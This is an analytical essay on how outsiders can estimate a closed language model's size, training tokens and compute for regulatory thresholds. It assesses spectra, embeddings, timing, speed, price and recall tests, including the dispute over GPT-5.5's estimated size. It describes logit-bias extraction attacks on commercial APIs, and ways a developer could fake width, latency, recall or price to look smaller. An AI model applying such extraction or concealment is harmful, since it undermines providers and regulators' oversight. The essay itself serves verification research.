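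The exponent separates poorly trained models from well-trained ones. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) found values as high as 12 in the original GPT, which it classes as poorly trained, and no higher than about 6 in the smallest GPT-2. But the averages for the three larger GPT-2 models were 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81, which are too close to reveal much about differences in training.

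Other choices can change α just as much. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), replacing the normalization layers of a 64-million-parameter model lowered its average α from 5.37 to 3.14, with the same number of training tokens.

Such statistics may also change little after early training. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fitted an exponent to the output scores of two Pythia models, rather than to their weights. The exponent was 1.48 to 1.50 at step 8,000 and 1.57 to 1.62 at step 143,000, the end of training. An 18-fold increase in tokens therefore raised it by only about 0.1, a change that differences between training recipes could easily hide.

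Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* with a measure based on the sum and product of the eigenvalues in a model's final layer. Over the training of two Pythia models, its correlation with loss on a test text was 0.986 and 0.965. Across finished models of different sizes, its correlation with benchmark accuracy was weaker, at −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. Even a perfect version of the measure would only be a proxy for the loss, which anyone with the weights can measure directly. Estimating the number of tokens from the loss would still require a scaling law.

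The embedding table offers more specific evidence because each token in the vocabulary has its own row. Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of these rows with how often the tokens appear in public text. Their baseline was the rows that no text ever uses, which had a median length of 0.23 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. They then used the relationship between length and frequency to estimate how often the single-byte tokens that spell out rare characters appeared in the model's training data.

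The estimates agreed with counts from public text to within a factor of 4 for Qwen3.8-27B and to within about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B they were 50 to 60 times too low, because row length rises with token frequency only up to a point, then falls. More importantly, the method estimates only a token's share of the training data, so Zhang and colleagues had to assume a total to turn shares into counts.

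The closest direct test of dataset size comes from image generation. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on 50 datasets of one to six images and found that larger datasets led to smaller changes in the weights. The experiment held every other setting fixed and compared the weights with those of the known starting model. An outsider checking a pretrained language model can't hold the other settings fixed and doesn't know the starting weights.

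Researchers have also trained networks to predict properties of other networks from their weights, including how many epochs they have trained for, according to *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026). The predicting networks learn from large collections of networks with recorded training histories, and building such a collection for frontier language models would mean training many of those models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to select web texts that could replace its training data. This method helps show what kind of data a developer used, but not how much.

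### The supply of text and the habits of developers

Without a reliable measurement, outsiders often assume that a developer used about as many tokens as its competitors, or as it used last time. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists ten open models from other developers, trained on 9 to 36 trillion tokens. A guess of 18 trillion would be within a factor of 2 for all ten, but 18 times too high for the paper's own models, which trained on 1 trillion. A developer's token count can also change quickly between models. The list gives 10 trillion for LFM-2-2.6B and 28 trillion for the smaller, later LFM-2.5-1.2B.

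Like the Qwen3.5 estimate in *Limite 1B*, Zhang and colleagues' counts for Qwen3.8 rest on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, because the developer has not published a newer total. Ouyang and colleagues found that token counts for leading 7-billion-parameter models grew nearly 50-fold in four years, or about 2.7-fold a year. If growth continued at anything like that rate, a total borrowed from a model one year older would be less than half the true figure.

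The supply of human-written text sets a looser limit. It caps the distinct tokens a developer can collect, but developers can train on more tokens than that by repeating text or adding synthetic text. Ouyang and colleagues expected developers to reach 100 trillion tokens despite warnings that internet text was running out, because models could generate more. The limit is also little help in detecting an understated token count, since it can only show that a claimed count is too high.

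The estimate for V4-Pro is 18 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of 2, if the habits of developers of small models carry over to one this large. By the plain rule, that means between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's reported 33 trillion tokens fit that range, but even if the assumption holds, the range is too wide to show whether V4-Pro is above or below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

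## Can a model's size be inferred when only an API is available?

Without a model's weights, outsiders have to estimate its parameter count, the N in C ≈ 6 × N × D, from indirect evidence. Token probabilities depend on the model's width, response times depend on its width and depth, and generation speed and price depend on how many parameters the chips read for each token.

### Width from token probabilities

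In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width, by the output matrix W. The result is a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × h.

The probability of token i is then e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

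Every list of V scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. If an outsider collects the scores for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of independent columns it has, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. H has d rows, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so the rank of Q is at most d.

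For example, with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 3, all the score lists would lie in one plane, and any of them could be constructed from two independent ones. An outsider can add prompts until the rank stops rising. The final rank equals the width if neither W nor H has redundant dimensions.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this argument into a practical measurement. Rounding errors give almost any measured matrix full rank, so they looked instead at singular values, which show how far a matrix extends in each independent direction and drop sharply after the d-th. In tests on six open models with widths up to 8,192, five results were within 1 of the true width. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only the 757 dimensions that the method found.

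Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they also accepted a "logit bias", a number to add to the score of any chosen token. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five alongside the original favorite, R. All five log-probabilities share the same denominator, which cancels when one is subtracted from another:

z_i − z_R = log p_i − log p_R − B.

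Each query therefore gives four scores relative to R. The method needs more than d prompts and more than d scores per prompt, so a model with a width of 4,096 takes at least 4.2 million queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured widths of 1,024 for its ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. They also measured two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked them not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths.

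Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same argument and did publish an estimate. They analyzed nearly 6,000 answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted answers could only have raised the rank. About 500 corrupted answers would account for the difference.

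That guess relies heavily on the tradition, which neither babbage-002 nor DeepSeek's V4-Pro follows. A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the measurement even if no answers were corrupted. The result is therefore better evidence that the width is at most about 4,650 than that it is exactly 4,096.

### From width to size

Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters. They cautioned that the total could be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture-of-experts model.

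*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the dimensions of 39 open models, which show that width is only loosely linked to parameter count. The models with a width of 4,096 all have between 7.3 and 9.7 billion parameters, but those with a width of 2,048 have between 1.2 and 30.5 billion in total, of which 1.2 to 3.4 billion are active. Larger mixture-of-experts models outside this set can deviate further. Solar Open 2, for example, has 250 billion parameters and a width of only 4,096.

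Even an exact width would therefore be almost no help in estimating total parameters, though it is a better guide to active parameters. For the 2,048 group, a guess in the middle of the range would be within a factor of 1.7 of every model's active count. But all of these models are small, and developers of frontier models may choose quite different proportions.

### Restricted APIs and false widths

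OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because an outsider who can set the logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias required shows how far the token's score was behind the highest score. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available.

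Removing logit bias is a better defence, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without that feature. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the generated token and no longer let users bias the scores. The cheap, exact measurement no longer works on those services.

A provider could also fake the width. Carlini and colleagues describe adding extra columns to the output matrix and random noise to the hidden vector, both too small to affect the predictions much. With this change, the smallest GPT-2 appeared to have a width of 1,024. Even without deception, the measured rank can overstate how many dimensions carry content. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how this happens when the model has a narrow nonlinear layer just below the last one.

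A company trying to stay below a compute threshold could make its model look narrower by passing the last hidden vector through a narrower linear layer before computing the scores. The rank of the scores can't exceed that layer's width, even if the rest of the model is as wide as before. The company would have to plan this before training or retrain the model afterward, and the predictions would probably get somewhat worse.

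### Width from sampled tokens

Ellis and colleagues designed their method, NightVision, for the restricted APIs. It uses only the log-probability of each generated token and the time the service takes to respond. (Their comparison of methods also includes one that needs only text, because it infers size from a model's recall of obscure facts.)

Without a logit bias, an outsider learns a token's probability only when the model generates that token. NightVision therefore samples repeatedly from 20,000 prompts, each made of five characters from sets such as Latin, Arabic, Braille and emoji. Such strings are rare in training data, so models spread their predictions over many tokens. Raising the temperature to 2 spreads the probability more evenly. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one.

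NightVision takes up to a million samples per prompt, but the resulting table of prompts and tokens still has many gaps. It drops the rows and columns with the most gaps until the table is complete, then applies the rank argument. The table's singular values fall gradually rather than sharply, so NightVision looks for a bend in their curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

Ellis and colleagues tested it on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for the mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. With too few samples, the method tends to underestimate the width. For Llama 3.1 8B, even with the largest number of samples, the bend fell between 1,655 and 3,077, well short of the true width of 4,096.

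### Depth from response time

A language model answers in two phases (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024, *Time Will Tell*). In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, taking a fairly constant time for each. Response times can be informative even when measured over the internet. Zhang and colleagues used them to infer, with 74.7% success, which category GPT-4o had assigned to a text.

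NightVision sends long prompts and asks for a single token, so that prefill takes up most of the response time. It then uses the relation

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α,

where T is the response time, L is the number of layers (the depth), ℓ is the prompt length in tokens and d is the width. The square comes from attention, because the number of pairs of tokens to compare grows with ℓ², and the work for each pair grows with the width. The model repeats this in every layer. Multiplying by the parameter matrices takes time proportional to ℓ × d², which matters less as prompts get longer.

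Ellis and colleagues estimate β and α from open models with known depth and width. They then time the target model at many prompt lengths, find the rate at which T grows with ℓ², and divide that rate by β × d to get the depth.

This method only works with long prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, attention requires as much computation as the parameter matrices at about 16,000 tokens, according to the formula Ellis and colleagues use to choose prompt lengths. IBM's Granite 3.0 models accept only 4,096 tokens, and the results for them were especially poor.

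Width and depth then give the parameter count:

P ≈ 2 × V × d + L × (2 + 2k + 3f) × d².

Here k is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, and f is the feed-forward inner width divided by the model's width. The first term covers the input embedding and output matrix, and the second covers the attention and feed-forward matrices in each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, k is 1/4 and f is 3.5, so the bracket equals 13. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters.

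Neither k nor f comes from the API, though. Ellis and colleagues look them up for known models and otherwise use Llama's values. Someone investigating a new closed model would have only Llama's values, so the published errors may be too low for that case.

When Ellis and colleagues gave NightVision the true width, its estimates of depth and total size were each off by about 53% on average for models of at least 3 billion parameters. Some estimates were much closer, including one of Qwen2.5-7B's size that was off by 14%. For smaller models, errors often exceeded 100%. When NightVision also estimated the width, the average errors for the larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for size. The paper does not explain why depth estimates were more accurate when the true width was not supplied.

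An error in the width affects the size estimate less than the d² in the formula suggests, because the method divides by the width to get the depth. The estimated number of parameters in the layers is therefore proportional to d. If the width is 25% too low, the depth comes out 33% too high and the size about 25% too low.

Percentage errors also understate how far off a low estimate can be. An estimate 65% too high is 1.65 times the true value, but one 65% too low is about a third of it.

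### Mixture-of-experts models and deployed services

The size formula assumes one feed-forward block per layer, so it cannot account for extra experts. This could help with compute estimates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, the formula with Llama's default proportions gives 3.2 billion parameters, close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters and far below its total of 30.5 billion. For V4-Pro, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives about 43 billion, 13% below the active count of 48.9 billion.

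This happens because the experts that process each token are together roughly the size of an ordinary feed-forward block. In V4-Pro, seven experts with an inner width of 3,072 each have a combined width exactly three times the model's width, compared with 3.5 times in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could choose other proportions, but for these two models the formula estimates active parameters much better than total parameters. Using it would still require an accurate figure for the model's depth.

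V4-Pro's depth would be difficult to infer from its response times because the model pools older tokens. Qwen3.5 models, many of whose layers use linear attention, needed a different timing slope in Ellis and colleagues' tests. Closed models also differ in how their response times scale. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarizes measurements from September 2026 in which the time to the first token grew quadratically with prompt length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A method that relies on ℓ² would have little quadratic growth to measure in the Claude models and could badly underestimate their depth.

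Timing estimates also depend on the provider's hardware. Ellis and colleagues timed models on single GPUs, one request at a time. A commercial service may spread a model over many chips, and its response times include time spent waiting for other users' requests. If a provider halved the prefill time by using twice as many chips, the inferred depth would also halve. NightVision does not test its timing estimates on deployed mixture-of-experts services or in varied serving environments.

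They do have a correction for different hardware, and the average error stayed at about 50% when they moved between NVIDIA's H200 and A100 chips. The correction compares the speed of a set of models on each platform and attributes the whole difference to the hardware. If all of a provider's models were deeper than the reference models, the correction would attribute the slowdown from their extra depth to the chips, and the depth estimates would be too low.

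NightVision is also expensive. It typically needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens per model, or 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias method. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median of 4 × 10¹¹ would cost $400,000. The full budget of a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts requires 20 billion requests, which a provider could easily notice and block. Almost all of the tokens are used to estimate the model's width. The timing part uses only 10 million tokens, or about $10 at the same price, and using more did little to improve its results for larger models.

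A provider that wanted to distort response times would need a delay that grows with prompt length, since the constant α absorbs a fixed delay. A delay proportional to ℓ² would make a model look deeper. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes software that could be adapted to add such a delay, though it was designed to stop users from learning about one another's prompts through shared caches. The software holds back a model's output to imitate the timing of a different kind of request, while the chips keep working at full speed.

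Making a model look shallower would require faster responses. Caching can speed up responses without any intent to deceive, because a service that has already processed the start of a prompt can reuse the results. Yan and Zhang cite latency reductions of up to 73%. NightVision builds its timing prompts by repeating a fixed passage, so an outsider testing a service with caching would have to begin each prompt with different text.

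### Size from generation speed

Generating text usually takes longer to move data than to do arithmetic. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and a faster model is therefore likely to be a smaller one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case of a single chip, a short prompt and a model that uses every parameter for every token:

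time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / F).

The first quantity is the time to read N parameters of p bytes each at a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second. The second is the time to do the arithmetic at F operations per second, with two operations per parameter for each of the b requests that the chip processes together. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

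An NVIDIA H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, reading them all for each token takes 70 / 3,300 of a second, or 21 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token of one request takes only 0.07 milliseconds.

One read of the parameters can serve many requests, so the chip can process up to 303 requests together before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user still gets 47 tokens per second, but at $2 per hour for the chip, the cost falls 303-fold, from about $11.80 per million tokens to $0.04. Real services save less because they also need memory for each user's text.

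An outsider can reverse the formula to find the largest model that could run at an observed speed:

N ≤ B / (p × tokens per second).

An H100 generating 100 tokens per second could run a model with at most 33 billion parameters, but this limit depends heavily on details that an API does not reveal.

| How the provider serves the model | Largest size at 100 tokens per second (billions of parameters) |
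|---|---|
| One H100, 8 bits per parameter, up to 303 requests together | 33 |
| Same, but 16 bits per parameter | 16.5 |
| Same, but 4 bits per parameter | 66 |
| Same, but 606 requests together | 16.5 |
| Same, but 75% of rated memory bandwidth | 25 |
| Same, but two tokens per pass through the model | 66 |
| Same, but eight chips with no communication delay | 264 |

These effects multiply. A provider using eight chips, 4-bit parameters and two tokens per pass could, in principle, run a model with over a trillion parameters at that speed. With one chip, 16-bit parameters and 75% of the bandwidth, the limit would be about 12 billion parameters.

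Communication between chips reduces the benefit of adding more, because the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer and every exchange causes a delay. When Erdil included this delay, the shortest possible time per token grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. This fits the best times for Google's PaLM models, which were 4 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

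That rule removes the need to know the number of chips, but only if the provider has chosen the fastest setup. Providers rarely do, because larger batches and fewer chips make each token cheaper. The rule also squares any error in the speed, so doubling the speed implies a model a quarter of the size.

Speculative decoding makes speed harder to interpret. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts g of them at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

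(1 − a^g) / (1 − a).

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, speculative decoding speeds up generation by a factor of about 3, before accounting for the time spent drafting. The output has the same probability distribution as it would without drafting, so users can't identify the technique from the text. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, which summarizes Erdil's work, says that the technique can double generation speed with large models at no extra cost. If the speed doubled, an outsider who used the square-root rule and didn't know about the drafting would underestimate the model's size by a factor of 4.

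Quantization has less effect on large models than the table suggests. Halving the number of bits doubles the speed limit of a single chip, but when communication delays also matter, Erdil's approximation implies a gain of only 26%.

For a mixture-of-experts model, speed can depend more on total parameters than on active ones. A single request to V4-Pro uses 6 of each layer's 384 routed experts, but different requests use different experts. If routing were random, a batch of 64 requests would use 63% of the experts and a batch of 256 would use 98%. With the larger batch, the chips would have to read nearly the whole model for each step, even though each token passes through only 3% of its parameters. An estimate based on memory traffic could therefore overstate N, and so the training compute, by up to 32 times.

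A provider can make its model look larger by slowing the service down, which costs almost nothing. To make the model look smaller, the provider would have to use smaller batches or more chips, which would make each token more expensive.

### Size from price

Price can help where speed is ambiguous, because a provider that uses expensive settings to run a large model quickly usually has to charge more. Estimating size from price still requires assumptions about hardware, batching and profit margin.

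In Erdil's model, the cost of serving a single set of weights can vary severalfold. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100 chips with speculative decoding, the model gives $1.31 per million tokens at 61 tokens per second with 8-bit parameters, and $7.33 at 71 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters. The provider's profit margin adds a similar uncertainty. A price of $10 implies a cost of $5 if the provider keeps half of it as profit, but $1 if the provider keeps nine-tenths.

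Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, nevertheless used speed and price to estimate GPT-4o's size for Epoch AI. OpenAI then charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and ran it at 100 to 150 tokens per second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modeled how quickly and cheaply NVIDIA's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o seemed to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

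The speeds alone give a similar but less precise estimate. Under the square-root rule, a model that runs 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo should be between 3 and 7 times smaller. This assumes that OpenAI ran both models with the same hardware and methods, but outsiders don't know whether it did. Erdil's starting figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 was also uncertain, because it comes from secondhand reports and OpenAI has not published the model's size.

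By similar reasoning, Erdil put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion parameters but gave no error range. This estimate depended more on the assumed profit margin. At $15 per million tokens and 60 tokens per second, Anthropic might have been able to run a model as large as GPT-4 at cost, so Erdil inferred a smaller model partly by expecting Anthropic to be making a substantial profit.

Size estimates based on older models' prices also go out of date quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall comes from smaller models and some from cheaper hardware, better serving methods or lower margins. An outsider who used last year's relationship between price and size would attribute the whole fall to smaller models.

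A provider could also make a small model look large by charging a high price, or a large model look small by selling access below cost. Selling below cost gets expensive as usage grows, unless the provider limits access.

Even if outsiders accept Erdil's factor of 2, the 200 billion figure is for GPT-4o's total parameters, and the compute rule uses only the active ones. If they could determine the active count and the number of training tokens to within a factor of 2 each, and the errors were independent, the compute estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have a range of 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

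## How closely does a model's recall of obscure facts track its size?

Recall is an attractive measure of a model's size for outsiders who can only send questions and read the answers. Unlike speed and price, it does not depend on the provider's profit margin or number of chips.

### Why recall takes parameters

A model can work out 17 × 23 with a general procedure, but it can't infer from its other knowledge that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. It has to store that fact in its parameters, which have limited capacity. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while Morris and colleagues found 3.6 in experiments with random text. In principle, this limit gives a lower bound on a model's size. A model that stores 100 billion bits of facts needs at least 50 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or about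 28 billion at 3.6.

Nobody can test a model on every fact it stores. A founding year picked from 200 equally likely candidates carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Even at 10 bits per answer, 1,400 correct answers would show only that a model stores 14,000 bits, which 7,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. To estimate a model's size, researchers therefore have to treat the questions as a sample and measure how accuracy rises with size across models whose sizes are known. The result is a statistical estimate, which can be too high as well as too low.

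### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li of Pine AI, a company that makes an AI assistant, published a test of this kind in April 2026 and later revised it. The test's public repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them using six "landmark" models, placing each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or in tier 7 if none did.

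| Tier | Landmark model | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
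| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

About 40% of the questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a quarter ask about computer scientists. On the questions about computer scientists, a model gets full credit only if it also names a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers.

In the revised version, a model's score A is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

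A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. Because of the exponent, one extra point raises the estimate by 16%, and five extra points double it.

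The line explains 91% of the variance in the scores. Li tested its predictions by leaving out each model in turn, refitting the line to the other 92 and predicting the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the predicted size.

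That interval is probably too narrow for an unfamiliar closed model. Li excluded open models that refused far too many questions or whose later training had damaged their recall. An outsider could notice constant refusals from a closed model, but would struggle to recognize damaged recall without already knowing the model's size. Such errors can be large. In the full results, a 671-billion-parameter derivative of DeepSeek V3.1 is estimated at 8 billion parameters.

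The test also misjudges the size of DeepSeek's V4 models when they answer without reasoning. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the test's estimate is 2.2 trillion if the model reasons before answering and only 181 billion if it answers directly. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the estimate from its direct answers is 1.5 trillion. Without reasoning, the test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, and both errors are well outside the 90% interval.

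Total parameters predict recall better than active ones. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameters explain 67% of the variance and active parameters 41%. This makes sense if different experts store different facts.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. In the first version of the test, most of these models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that makes any trend hard to see. The median prediction error was only 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

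### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In the first version, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Sturgeon and Chan then reproduced the work and found two significant faults.

One error was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. A small model that got 10% of a hard tier right, refused 10% and got 80% wrong should therefore have scored −0.7 for that tier. The paper said that such negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This floor mostly raised the scores of small models, which tend to guess rather than refuse. That flattened the fitted line, so a given lead in accuracy implied a larger lead in size. Ten more points of accuracy implied about 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor, compared with about 2.3 times as many without it.

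The other fault was in the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, because more than one established researcher had the same name. The answer key for a question about the highest peak in Bangladesh did not reflect newer surveys. Most of the flagged questions were in the hard tiers, which distinguish large models from one another.

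| Version | Wrong answers | Questions removed | GPT-5.5 (trillions of parameters) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April 2026 | −1, with floor | 0 | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29 |
| Sturgeon and Chan | −1, no floor | 131 | 1.5 | 0.26 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised | 0 | 89 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

Removing the floor accounts for most of the drop. Li later calculated that this change alone lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion.

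Sturgeon and Chan didn't put much trust in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion either, because they saw the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable. A reasonable objection to their correction is that the floor made the test better at predicting known sizes. Removing it cut the explained variance from 92% to 82% and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7.

I don't think that objection rescues the 9.7 trillion.

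A good fit to open models is weak evidence for where the line should go beyond the largest of them. In the revised data, with a penalty of a quarter of a point, the line explains 94% of the variance with the floor and 93% without it, but the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.1 trillion parameters with the floor and 3.0 trillion without it.

Li accepted the criticisms in a reply, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li also recalculated the estimate for GPT-5.5 with different penalties, floors and calibration models. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

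The revised version scores a wrong answer as zero, the same as a refusal. No tier can then have a negative score, so the floor makes no difference. This is a sensible way to remove a choice that had changed the answer several times over, but the 4.7 trillion estimate is still uncertain, because the same scoring gave 7.6 trillion in Li's reply. According to Li, removing the faulty questions moved individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must have another cause, perhaps the change in calibration models.

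Pine AI's repository is also inconsistent with the revised paper. The paper gives GPT-4.1 a score of 77.2% and a size of 2.2 trillion parameters. The formula in the repository's instructions would convert that score to 5.2 trillion, while the sample output on the same page shows a score of 63.9% and a size of 400 billion.

Estimates above a trillion parameters are also poorly supported, because the only calibration models of about that size or larger are V4-Pro and several versions of Kimi K2. GPT-5.5's estimate is three times V4-Pro's true size, and fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models would raise that estimate to 5.5 trillion. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a further problem, because tier 6 consists of questions it answered correctly. The first version put the model at about 41 trillion parameters, and the revised table of frontier estimates leaves out the whole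 Gemini 3 family.

Both the link between recall and size and the finding that newer models of a given size recall no more than older ones still held after the dispute. Sturgeon and Chan tested the second finding in several ways and could not overturn it. In the revised data, scores at a fixed size rise by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, rise by about 2 points a month. The Densing Law, a claim that models' capability per parameter doubles every few months, therefore does not seem to hold for obscure facts. This gives recall an advantage over price as a way to estimate size, because an outsider can calibrate a recall test on older models without expecting the relationship to have shifted.

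### Refusals and deliberate concealment

The revised test puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to refusals, although Anthropic could have made each model smaller than the last. The later versions more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts that as not knowing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, the question set's entry in a database of AI tests, also counts refusals as wrong.

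Refusals can greatly lower a model's estimated size. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall, which corresponds to about 49 billion parameters, and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion. Correctly answering every tier 5 question it refused would have raised Sonnet 4's estimate almost sixfold.

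Penalizing wrong answers helps cautious models, but the right penalty is unclear. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two points, Opus 4.7 appears slightly larger, at 1.5 trillion parameters to GPT-4.1's 1.3 trillion. Neither developer has published its model's true size, so neither ordering can be checked.

Li recommends treating the estimate as a lower bound for models that refuse a lot. This is reasonable if refusals are the only source of error, but other errors can push the estimate above the true size, as with V4-Flash.

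Scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Across 30 pairs of results with and without reasoning, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from −11 to +17. Reasoning can't add facts to the parameters, so it presumably raises scores by helping the model retrieve facts it already had.

A developer who wanted a model to look small could train it to refuse obscure questions or, more thoroughly, remove the facts from its training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text, which learn very few facts. On LAMA, a set of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymized text. An ordinary model with only 135 million parameters scored 12.5%. Low recall is therefore weak evidence that a model is small, especially if its developer has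 a reason to hide its size.

Making a model look large is even easier. The questions and answers are public, and memorizing all 1,400 would take up a negligible part of any language model's capacity. A perfect score would correspond to about 58 trillion parameters. A service that secretly searched the web could also score far higher than its model would alone.

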